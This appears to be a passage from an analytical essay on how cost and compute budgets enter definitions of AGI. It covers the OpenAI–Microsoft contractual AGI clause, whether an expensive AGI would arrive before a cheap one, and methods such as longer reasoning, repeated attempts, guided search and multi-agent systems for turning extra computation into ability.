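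They deliberately set the figure above what 90% of workers earn today because they didn't want to win the argument on a technicality. They also thought $25 might be a more ordinary wage by 2043. Still, any fixed figure gives odd results for some jobs. A machine that did a surgeon's work for $100 an hour would fail the test, even though it would save hospitals a great deal of money. The test would also pass a machine that sewed shirts for $20 an hour, which is several times what a garment worker costs in a poor country.

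### Budgets of computation

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, states its milestones in computation instead of dollars. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system whose agents each finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. With 5% of its compute budget, the company must be able to run 30 agents at that speed for every human research engineer it has.

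One can convert this into a price. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computation and employs 500 research engineers. Five percent of the budget is $500 million. For that, the company must get 15,000 agents that each do the work of 30 top engineers, which is as much as 450,000 top engineers could do:

$500 million / (500 × 30 × 30) ≈ $1,100 per engineer-year

A superhuman coder is therefore far cheaper than a person at any plausible salary.

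In December 2025 the group changed its main milestone to the "Automated Coder". The company must be able to remove all its human coders and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The compute allowance is again 5%, but now the $500 million only has to replace the 500 engineers, so the system can cost up to $1 million per engineer. If each engineer costs the company $600,000 a year, the cost ratio could be as high as 1.7. In this example, an Automated Coder can therefore cost more than the engineers it replaces, while a superhuman coder can't. The AI Futures Project notes that the newer milestone has a weaker efficiency requirement. Here it is weaker by a factor of 900, even before allowing for the gap between the best engineer and the average one.

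In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project also describes the milestone in plain language, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later update uses nearly the same wording. Price matters here only as part of the company's overall judgment. A company that couldn't hire enough good engineers at any salary might keep the AI even if it cost more than the staff.

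The "Superhuman AI Researcher" must be as good as the top human researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them, using 1% of the company's compute. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder, with a separate 5% allowance for coding. The allowance for research is smaller because companies currently use less labor for choosing experiments than for coding. Neither milestone requires the 30-fold speed or 30-fold number of copies that the definition of the superhuman coder did.

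The milestone closest to the usual idea of AGI is "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", which matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, it must be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. The definition limits computing power but sets no limit based on wages, so a system would still qualify if that much computing cost more than the workers in those jobs earn.

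Measurements of AI ability can also include cost. METR's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Lifland and Jurkovic added the condition that the AI finish at least as quickly and cheaply as the person. They thought this made no difference to METR's results at the time, because METR had spent less on computation than a human would have cost. The condition would matter a great deal for a system that needed thousands of dollars of computation to finish an afternoon's work.

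### A profit test in a contract

For several years, a large amount of money depended on what OpenAI and Microsoft meant by AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

The original 2019 contract defined AGI without mentioning price. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition, which matches OpenAI's charter almost word for word.

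A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by profit instead. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison quotes the report from a TechCrunch summary. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, and the figure came from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's plans from early 2023, which came out in court, set a target return of $92 billion. That target makes a profit cap of about $100 billion believable, but it doesn't confirm that anyone used the sum to define AGI.

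Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, which is presumably why a contract would use it. But as a test of AGI, it can produce both false positives and false negatives. If OpenAI sold AI labor for $30 an hour and it cost $20 to supply, the company would need to sell 10 billion hours to make $100 billion, which is a year's work for about five million people. That would be impressive evidence of useful ability, but a narrow product with enough customers, such as a very good advertising system, could earn the same sum. A real AGI might earn very little if it was too expensive to attract customers, or if several competitors had one and undercut each other. The reported wording also refers to an *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might have been able to invoke it before earning the money.

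OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that addressed this by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Until the panel did so, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights. Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if they counted as AGI. The announcement did not define AGI for the panel or include a profit figure. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition had not changed, but again did not give it.

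Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI trigger from the payments. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, both take the new wording to mean that the "until AGI" condition has gone. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls the wording an apparent reference to the clause.

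They are very likely right about the payments and the exclusive license, which now depend on dates or have ended. But AGI may still affect Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October terms, those rights would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, and the April announcement doesn't mention them.

### Four thresholds

These definitions mix up several questions about ability, price and use. It helps to separate four thresholds:

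- Capable at any price: the system can do the work, whatever it costs.
- Cost parity: it can do the work for the same cost as a competent person, a cost ratio of 1.
- Clearly cheaper than people: the ratio is far enough below 1 that an employer would go to the trouble of reorganizing the work. There is no agreed margin, but half the cost of a person is a reasonable working figure.
- Deployed at scale: enough copies are at work to do a substantial share of what people used to do.

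| Definition | Condition on price or use | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter and the 2019 contract | None | Capable at any price |
| Automated Coder | 5% of the company's compute | Capable at any price, within a budget |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Any 10% of US remote jobs on half of US AI compute | Capable at any price, if there are enough chips |
| Open Philanthropy's contest | Roughly human cost or less | Cost parity |
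| AI Impacts survey | Cheaper than people at every task | Clearly cheaper, for most tasks |
| Superhuman coder | 900 times the staff's output on 5% of compute | Clearly cheaper |
| Transformative AGI | Under $25 an hour and in wide use | Deployed at scale |
| Reported OpenAI and Microsoft test | About $100 billion in profits | None of the four |

Suppose the imaginary office system described earlier costs $1,000 for each hour of work that a person would have done. If it instead cost $1,000 for each hour it ran, and worked ten times as fast as a person, the price per hour of human work would be only $100.

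The system is capable at a price of $1,000 for work that takes a person an hour. Compared with an employee who costs $50 an hour, its cost ratio is 20, so its price must fall by 95% to reach cost parity and by 97.5% to reach half the employee's cost. Compared with a consultant who charges $1,500 an hour, the ratio is 0.67. The system would therefore be past cost parity in the consultant's job from its first day, but far from it in most other jobs.

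Using this system to do the work of a million people, each working 2,000 hours a year, would cost $2 trillion a year at $1,000 an hour, compared with $50 billion at $25 an hour. So if office work is enough to satisfy the charter, OpenAI could call the system AGI, while the contest's judges would have to say that AGI had not arrived.

A system could cross these thresholds in a different order. A government might deploy one widely in wartime even if it cost more than people. A system that was clearly cheaper than people might stay rare because chips were scarce or the law restricted its use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore treat chip production and regulation as separate obstacles.

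### Whether price belongs in the definition

The main reason to include price is that it affects the consequences of AGI. Few employers would use an overpriced AGI, so economists could infer little from its existence about wages or jobs in the following year. Ignoring price altogether also creates a logical problem. A simple program that wrote out every possible text of a given length would eventually produce a correct proof or a working design, and could pick it out if it had a reliable way to check answers, but it would need more computation than the world could ever supply. "Capable at any price" therefore has to mean a price that somebody could pay.

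A price condition makes AGI depend on conditions outside the system. A machine could become AGI because wages rose, or stop being AGI because electricity became more expensive. The same machine could be AGI in Zurich but not in Dhaka, where wages are lower. This dependence is acceptable in a forecast about jobs, but strange in a description of what a machine can do.

The more serious objection is that some uses matter even if they happen only once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish two kinds of threat that AI might pose to humanity. In the first, AI takes over ordinary work in bulk, so its cost is crucial. In the second, a superhuman system does something exceptional, such as designing a virus to wipe people out. They argue that cost is irrelevant to the second kind, because the virus only has to be designed once. The cost ratio is also undefined for a task that no person can do, since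 there is no human cost to divide by.

It seems better to describe a system's ability and price separately than to choose one definition for every purpose. A labor economist can wait to call a system AGI until it costs no more than human workers, but someone worried about engineered viruses can't, because even an expensive system could help make one.

Even so, "irrelevant" is too strong. At $1,000 an hour, a project that took 100,000 hours of work would cost $100 million, which many governments and large companies could afford. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the expected cost of a success would be $100 billion, which very few could afford.

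## Why a costly version might come first

The difference between what a system can do and what it costs matters most if an expensive AGI would exist for some time before a cheap one. The argument that it would has three premises:

1. People usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and one way to be worse is to cost more.
2. Developers can use inference compute in place of some training compute, which brings an ability forward but makes each use more expensive.
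3. Some buyers will pay far more than ordinary wages for speed or a scarce skill, so the expensive version is worth building.

If all three are true, the first AGI-like system would probably be overpriced for most work.

### Worse versions come first

The idea that worse versions come first was central to a debate about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. His forecast was about growth, not price. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in one year. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

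A worse version could be less able, more expensive, or both. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* separates how well a system does its tasks, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it is available. An expensive early AGI would do well on ability and timing but badly on cost. Christiano wrote that if generality is very useful, designers will get it early "at the expense of other desiderata (like cost or speed)". In an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said that people can do almost any task with a lot of compute at first, and with less as the technology improves.

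Steam engines came up in the debate as an example. The earliest ones wasted most of their fuel, and people used them as pumps, often at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. Engines had to become much more efficient before they could move their own weight. Chess is a closer parallel. IBM needed a purpose-built supercomputer to beat the world champion in 1997, and stronger programs now run on phones.

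But the early steam engines were also less capable than later ones. The chatbots of 2023 were cheap, and their weakness was that they could not do most jobs. So we can't tell from history whether the developers of an early AGI would compromise on ability or on cost.

### Abilities that arrive suddenly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, doubts that a useful but inferior version has to come first. Yudkowsky argues that there is always some precursor, but it may be useless. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none of them was a plane that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

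He also uses the example of a nuclear pile, where neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the last. Piles with factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical in design, but after 10,000 generations the reaction has shrunk about 22,000-fold in the first and grown about 22,000-fold in the second.

Christiano replied that big jumps tend to happen where few people have been trying. In his view, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo got so far ahead because a large lab had taken over from individual programmers. Pulling ahead like that is harder in an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars, as AI now does.

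Most of Yudkowsky's examples are about ability, and a new ability can arrive suddenly and still be expensive. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew when earlier ones hadn't, but for years afterwards trains carried people and parcels much more cheaply. Yudkowsky expects the decisive AI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. That prototype could cost too much to sell. If he is right, an expensive version might still come first, but the public would never see it as a product.

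His objection is more damaging if the last obstacle to AGI is a missing idea. A developer who is short of computation can spend more on each task and succeed, though at high cost. But if the developer lacks an idea, no amount of spending may be enough, and the system may be cheap soon after the developer finds the idea.

### Trading training for inference

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for Open Philanthropy and separate from Christiano's essay, models how quickly AI might reach and pass human ability. It assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. In the model, a developer who can't afford that much training can make up part of the difference by using more compute to run the system. AGI then arrives earlier but costs more to use.

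Reasoning models, which reason before they answer, provide some evidence that this trade is possible. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares how many tokens different models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. One model needed 111,300 tokens, while a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. MIRI considers this consistent with an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

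The trade may be better than it looks from the token counts, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* finds that a single inference usually takes close to the square root of the training compute. If that holds here, the model with a tenth of the training compute needs about a third as much compute per token, so using 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much compute.

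As MIRI points out, this trade has limits, so a developer cannot keep shrinking the training run and making up for it with more compute when the model runs. A developer can also do the reverse and spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, which makes sense if they expect billions of requests.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rule for choosing. If a developer can save β orders of magnitude of training compute by spending α more orders of magnitude on inference, the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute is

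training share = α / (α + β)

inference share = β / (α + β)

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the developer has 300 units of compute. The rule gives 200 units to training and 100 to inference. An equal split would waste some compute. Starting from 150 units of each, the developer could raise training by 0.1 orders of magnitude, to 189, and cut inference by 0.2, to 95. The system would be just as good but would use only 284 units in total.

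The inference share has to cover every use of the model, so the amount available for each use depends on how many there are. Suppose training and inference trade off one for one and a company has $20 billion to spend. It should split the money evenly, with $10 billion for each. If its customers bring 10 million working years of tasks, it can spend $1,000 on inference per working year. If they bring only 10,000, it can spend $1 million per working year, and the system will be much more capable, within the limits of the trade-off. A company could therefore offer a new level of ability to a few customers at a very high price before it could offer the same ability to everyone. This is a better reason to expect an expensive version first than the history of steam engines.

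### If training dominates the bill

For most of his analysis, Davidson ignores the price of running AI. He notes that a chip that does about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second rented for $1 an hour. A standard estimate for the human brain is 10<sup>15</sup>, so ten such chips could match a brain for $10 an hour. Since chips would keep getting cheaper, he expects AI to do any task for less than a person as soon as it can do the task at all. In a footnote, he allows that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

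Davidson mainly expects what Ord described as the older view, that the first AGI would be expensive to build but cheap to use. The argument for this is strong. Running one copy takes so much less computation than training that anyone who can afford to train an AGI can afford to run a great many copies. In a common version of the argument, the computers that trained the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. A developer who rented those computers would have to pay again, but investors who had funded a speculative training run would hardly refuse to fund the use of an AGI.

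In the default settings of the model, training an AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more computation than running one for a working year of 2,000 hours. The figure is correct for those settings. Training takes 10<sup>36</sup> operations, running takes about 1.67 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, and 2,000 hours is 7.2 million seconds:

one working year = 1.67 × 10<sup>16</sup> × 7.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

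training / one working year = 10<sup>36</sup> / (1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>) ≈ 8 × 10<sup>12</sup>

With that ratio, a company that spent $100 billion to train an AGI could run it for a working year for about one cent.

Even replacing much of the training with extra inference would not make this system overpriced. Suppose AGI needed 100 times as much training as the company could afford. At the same ratio, a fully trained system would cost about $1.20 a year to run. In the least favourable case, replacing each tenfold increase in training takes 100 times as much inference, so the company could make up the shortfall with 10,000 times as much inference. A working year would then cost about $12,000, less than most salaries in rich countries.

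However, the gap of 13 orders of magnitude between training and running depends heavily on the assumed size of the training run. The figure of 10<sup>36</sup> operations is based on the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms would reduce it. That figure is 10 billion times the size of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is itself ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If Epoch AI's square-root pattern holds, a smaller training run would also mean a smaller gap.

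For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the pattern implies about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per token. A person who talked for 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, at 130 words a minute would produce about 21 million tokens. The model would need about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations to write as much, so training it would take roughly 500,000 times as much computation.

This estimate is rough because the pattern comes from data collected by 2022, and newer models may not follow it. Even so, by this estimate, running AI at the pace of human speech is very cheap. At the leading models' price of $40 per million output tokens, 21 million tokens cost about $830, excluding input.

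The objection may not hold for reasoning models, because they can write far more than a person could say. If a system needed 1,000 tokens for each one in the example, a working year would cost $830,000. The computation used for training would be enough to run only about 500 copies for a year, not several hundred million. The objection is therefore right about a model that can do the job with a modest number of tokens, but not if the first system to do the job needs thousands of times as many.

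### Who would pay

An expensive version of AGI can be possible for years without anyone building it, because developers have little reason to build an expensive system that nobody wants to use. Christiano thought in 2018 that people could already have built a universal AI, one that would learn on its own and reach any level of ability given enough time. He suggested that nobody had because it would be extremely slow and universality didn't yet improve performance much.

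Speed is one reason to pay more for an AI system than for a human worker. Suppose a fault stops a factory, which loses $50,000 for every hour it is closed. An engineer can find the fault in ten hours for $1,200, while an AI system can find it in one hour for $60,000. The cost ratio is 50, but the factory should use the AI because its total loss would be $110,000, compared with about $501,000 if it waited for the engineer.

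In many industries, though, faster thinking wouldn't save much time. Yudkowsky argues that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when the company then needs years to get permission to sell it. He thinks much of the economy is like this. A buyer in such an industry has no reason to pay 50 times the wage for a quicker design.

AI companies might be the best customers for their own expensive systems. They face fewer outside delays when they use AI in their own research, and a lead over competitors could be worth far more than the salaries they would save. In 2021 Christiano described a future in which Google spent hundreds of billions of dollars to automate AI research. A company spending that much might accept a cost ratio of 10 or more, so even a very expensive AGI would probably find some buyers.

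### Could AGI stay too expensive?

A stronger claim, made on the forum LessWrong in spring 2025, was that AGI might be too expensive to use widely even after it was built. The argument started from a rumour that OpenAI would charge $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year, for its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. METR estimated that a human expert cost $143.61 an hour, or about $287,000 for a 2,000-hour year, so AI already seemed to cost almost as much as an expert.

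The author then extrapolated from ARC-AGI-1, an early version of ARC Prize's puzzle tests. At its low setting, o3 cost about $200 per puzzle, 133 times as much as its predecessor o1 at the same setting. The author guessed that the smallest model of a fifth generation would cost about as much per task as o3, and that the smallest of a sixth would cost tens of thousands of dollars per task. Another 133-fold rise from $200 gives $26,600, enough to hire METR's expert for 185 hours, or a little over a month of full-time work.

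Nobody would pay that much unless the AI replaced weeks of human work. METR found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, which suggested that AI would not replace a month of work until between late 2028 and early 2031. OpenAI was releasing new models every three or four months. If both trends continued, the models would become too expensive to use before they could do tasks long enough to justify the price.

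A related calculation estimated how many tasks the world's electricity could power. It assumed that o3 needs at least one kilowatt-hour per task and that a harder, human-level task would need 100 times as much, though the second figure was a guess. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, enough for about 300 billion of the harder tasks, or fewer than a billion a day.

The price rumour was wrong. People had combined two things The Information had reported, that OpenAI believed it could charge $20,000 a month for doctorate-level AI and that o3 and o4-mini were about to come out. In a correction, the author called the rumour fake and said the cost of the new models was still unknown. The extrapolation did not depend on the rumour, but it was very weak without it because it relied on a few price changes on one set of puzzles.

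One reader replied that the first models with a new ability might be extremely expensive, but that this wouldn't mean human-level performance would stay expensive forever. The reader also noted that, in METR's data, AI cost far less than people when it succeeded. The author answered that the comparison should include failed attempts. Including them is fair and could change the result for long tasks, but it doesn't show that the price would stay high.

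Within months of o1, OpenAI released o3-mini, which by the author's own figures did about as well on the puzzles at the medium and high settings for between a twentieth and a twenty-eighth of the cost. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the research organization FAR.AI's website, describes the general pattern: reasoning models do better when more money is spent on running them, but the price of any given level of performance falls rapidly.

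Later prices are also evidence against the extrapolation. GPT-6 Luna costs 50 cents per million output tokens, so a single task would have to use 40 billion of them to cost $20,000.

### When the argument holds

The argument applies only to abilities that a system can gain from more computation. Extra attempts help with a proof or a program because a verifier can pick out one that works. They help much less when a system retains nothing it learned the day before.

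The extra computation also has to be large for the system to cost more than an employee. At $40 per million output tokens, a system that replaced a $100,000-a-year employee would cost more only if it wrote more than about 120 times as many tokens in a year as a person could speak. For a $30,000-a-year employee, the threshold is about 36 times. Failed attempts and the cost of checking would lower these thresholds.

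For a costly version to come first, developers must also be unable or unwilling to get the same ability from more training. They might lack the money or chips for a bigger training run, or expect too few customers to recover its cost. If a slightly bigger run were enough, a company with millions of customers would probably pay for it and sell the resulting model cheaply.

Finally, some buyers must want the system before its price falls. At a cost ratio of 5, the system would reach cost parity in a little over two years if its price halved every year, or in about eight months if its price fell tenfold every year. In the second case, many employers would do better to wait.

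## How extra computation is turned into ability

A developer who wants to use more computation on a task can run a larger model, let the model reason for longer, make many attempts and keep the best, use a scoring model to guide a search, or have several AI agents work together. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and then choosing the next action. Developers often combine these methods, which all raise the cost of the task but fail in different situations.

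### A larger model

A model produces each token by running the text so far through a long series of calculations that use its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. A larger model has more parameters, so it does more arithmetic per token and can draw on knowledge and skills that a smaller model has no room to store.

The benefit of extra computation varies widely from task to task. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a model that comes in three sizes. The largest, Sol, costs $30 per million output tokens, and the smallest, Luna, costs $6. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer, Sol scored only four points higher than Luna (88.8% against 84.7%). On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it scored almost 25 points higher (83% against 58.5%). On one of OpenAI's tests of AI research, the middle size, Terra, scored higher than Sol (14.5% against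 9.7%).

A larger model doesn't help if it didn't learn the skill in training, and the customer pays its higher price for every token, including the easy ones. A smaller model that generates more tokens may be better value. OpenAI tells developers that Luna and Terra, with more computation per task, can often match its earlier flagship models for much less money.

### Longer reasoning

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, however hard the question is, so it has to write more tokens to put more work into a hard question. It is given the question and a limit on length, and it writes intermediate results before its final answer. Each result becomes part of the text the model works from, so it can build on that result, test it or abandon it. People do something similar when they multiply large numbers on paper.

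More time can help a good deal. On ExploitGym, where agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Sol succeeded on 24.9% of tasks within two hours and 33.7% within six. The longer limit allowed up to three times the work and led to about a third more successes.

Long reasoning can fail because the model gets stuck. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. When the models got no feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of the five tests ended with tokens left because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

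The other limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Ord gives Sol's as one million tokens. When an agent's work outgrows the window, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may leave out something important, such as why an earlier fix failed. Ord guesses that extra reasoning brings somewhat smaller gains once compaction starts, but the usual measurements stop before then.

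### What reinforcement learning adds

A model that has only learned to predict text has had little practice at working on one problem for thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, provides that practice:

1. The developer gives the model a problem with an answer that a program can check.
2. The model writes many attempts, each with its own reasoning.
3. The program marks each final answer right or wrong.
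4. Training adjusts the model's numbers so that reasoning like that in the successful attempts becomes more likely.

If attempts in which the model checks its arithmetic succeed more often, training makes checking more common, even if nobody tells the model to check. After many thousands of problems, the model can make good use of longer reasoning that would not have helped it before.

Researchers disagree about how much computation this training needs compared with letting a model reason for longer. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. One showed the score rising with reinforcement learning compute and the other with inference compute. Toby Ord read from these graphs that 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold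 increase. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

At that rate, training needs about 3.6 tenfold increases in compute (60/16.5) to deliver the same 60 points, or roughly 4,300 times more compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord treats the training slope as half the inference slope, so he doubles the number of tenfold increases from two to four and concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He argues that companies could afford such increases only because they started from a very low base. Most further gains from this kind of training would then require models to write many times more tokens, which raises the cost of every use.

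Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But it cautions against relying on the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the slopes are estimated from a handful of points. Ord checked his rule against o3's training curve and later models and got broadly consistent results, but outsiders lack many of the details that affect such curves.

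Training methods have probably improved too. Epoch AI cites a study in which scores on comparable tests rose more than twice as steeply with one reinforcement learning method as with another, though the study used much less computation than o1 or o3 did. If the training graph had been twice as steep, 100 times more training would have matched 100 times more inference, closing Ord's gap. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, when it was a small part of the total cost.

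The comparison is also limited to problems a model can already solve with enough reasoning. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning enables some tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference.

Ord makes a broader claim in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, but some evidence goes against it. McFadyen and colleagues found that in four of six tests, newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve, so those models were not improving only by writing more. Ord's claim still seems right in direction for the first reasoning models, but the factor of 10,000 is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

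### Many attempts and a way to choose

A developer can also run the same model on the same task many times. The attempts differ because a model picks each token partly at random. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Therefore

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

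Suppose *p* is 2%. Ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%

It takes 228 attempts to reach 99%. A model that almost always fails can therefore become fairly dependable without any change to the model.

Such a system can be capable of a task and still cost more than a person. If a verifier stops the process at the first success, each success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, or 50 when *p* is 2%. At $5 an attempt, a success costs $250 on average. If a person would do the task for $100, the cost ratio is 2.5. If a better model raises *p* to 10% at the same price per attempt, the average cost of a success falls to $50 and the ratio to 0.5.

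The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but the system still needs a way to identify the correct answer. A proof checker can do that almost perfectly, but many verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of incorrect ones. If 20 out of 1,000 attempts are correct, it accepts those 20 and 49 of the 980 incorrect ones. The first answer it accepts has only a 29% chance of being right, and making more attempts doesn't change that.

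Without a verifier, the system can choose the answer that occurs most often. This works if the correct answer is common and the errors vary. If only 2% of attempts are correct, a wrong answer that appears in 10% of them will outnumber the correct one.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of feedback directly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, repeated submissions raised the model's score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates the benefit to a real user, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and a user would have to know which one.

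The other condition is that the attempts are independent. Copies of the same model have the same gaps in knowledge and may misread an instruction in the same way, so they often fail together. The average success rate on a test doesn't show how often this happens. An average of 2% over 100 tasks could mean the model has a 2% chance on each task, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve about 87 of them. It could also mean the model always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98, in which case 100 attempts at each would still solve only two.

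Real results fall between these cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The older model, Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved 96% within four. GPT-6 Astra solved 88% in one attempt, more than Sol solved in four, and 99.2% within four.

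### Search with a scoring model

A guided search evaluates partial solutions, whereas the methods described so far evaluate only complete answers. It needs a problem that breaks into steps, a model that proposes steps, and a second model that scores how promising a partial solution is. The system proposes several first steps, scores them and keeps the best few. It then proposes next steps for each of those, repeats this until it has complete solutions, and outputs the one with the highest score. The Go program AlphaGo used a search of this kind, in which one network suggested moves and another estimated the chance of winning.

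Discarding weak partial solutions early can greatly reduce the computation a search needs. If a problem has ten steps with four options at each, there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, complete solutions. A search that keeps the three best partial solutions after each step scores at most 12 options a step, or 120 in all.

The result then depends on the scoring model. If the model has a 95% chance of keeping the correct path at each step, that path remains after all ten steps only about 60% of the time, and the search cannot recover a path it has discarded. A scoring model may also overrate a certain kind of bad answer, such as one that is long and confident. A bigger search then makes the results worse, because it is more likely to find an answer that the model overrates.

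The rules of Go define every legal move and determine who has won. Most office work has neither feature, and there is much less evidence about guided search for such work. McFadyen and colleagues did not test guided search, and they warn that including it might have changed their results. In a small pilot, they found that having a language model choose among finished answers could recover much of the performance a user would lose by not knowing which answer was right, but only on some tests.

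### Many agents

Several agents can also divide a task between them if a person or a lead agent can split it into parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research, creates other agents to search for information in parallel, and then combines their findings into one answer. Other agents can check the result for mistakes.

Each agent in a group has its own context window, so the group can read far more than one agent could. The group also finishes sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Anthropic's multi-agent system uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.

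Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried this on a much larger task by having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Writing a compiler is an unusually suitable task because the work splits into parts and tests can check it automatically. Carlini stresses that the tests kept the agents on track without human supervision.

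Some agents in a group can run on cheaper models. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, used groups of agents to rebuild the database program SQLite. The strongest models planned the work, and cheaper ones generally carried it out. Every mix of models produced work of similar quality, but the costs varied enormously.

Dividing a task among agents goes wrong when the parts depend on each other. Each agent can give the others only a summary of what it has learned, and one agent's mistake may spread to everybody's work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four ways of organizing a group, across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The groups' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that divided neatly into parts, to 70% worse, on planning in a game where each step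 depended on the last. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. But they gave a group the same total computation as a single agent, so each member had less to work with. A company trying to buy more ability would instead increase the total.

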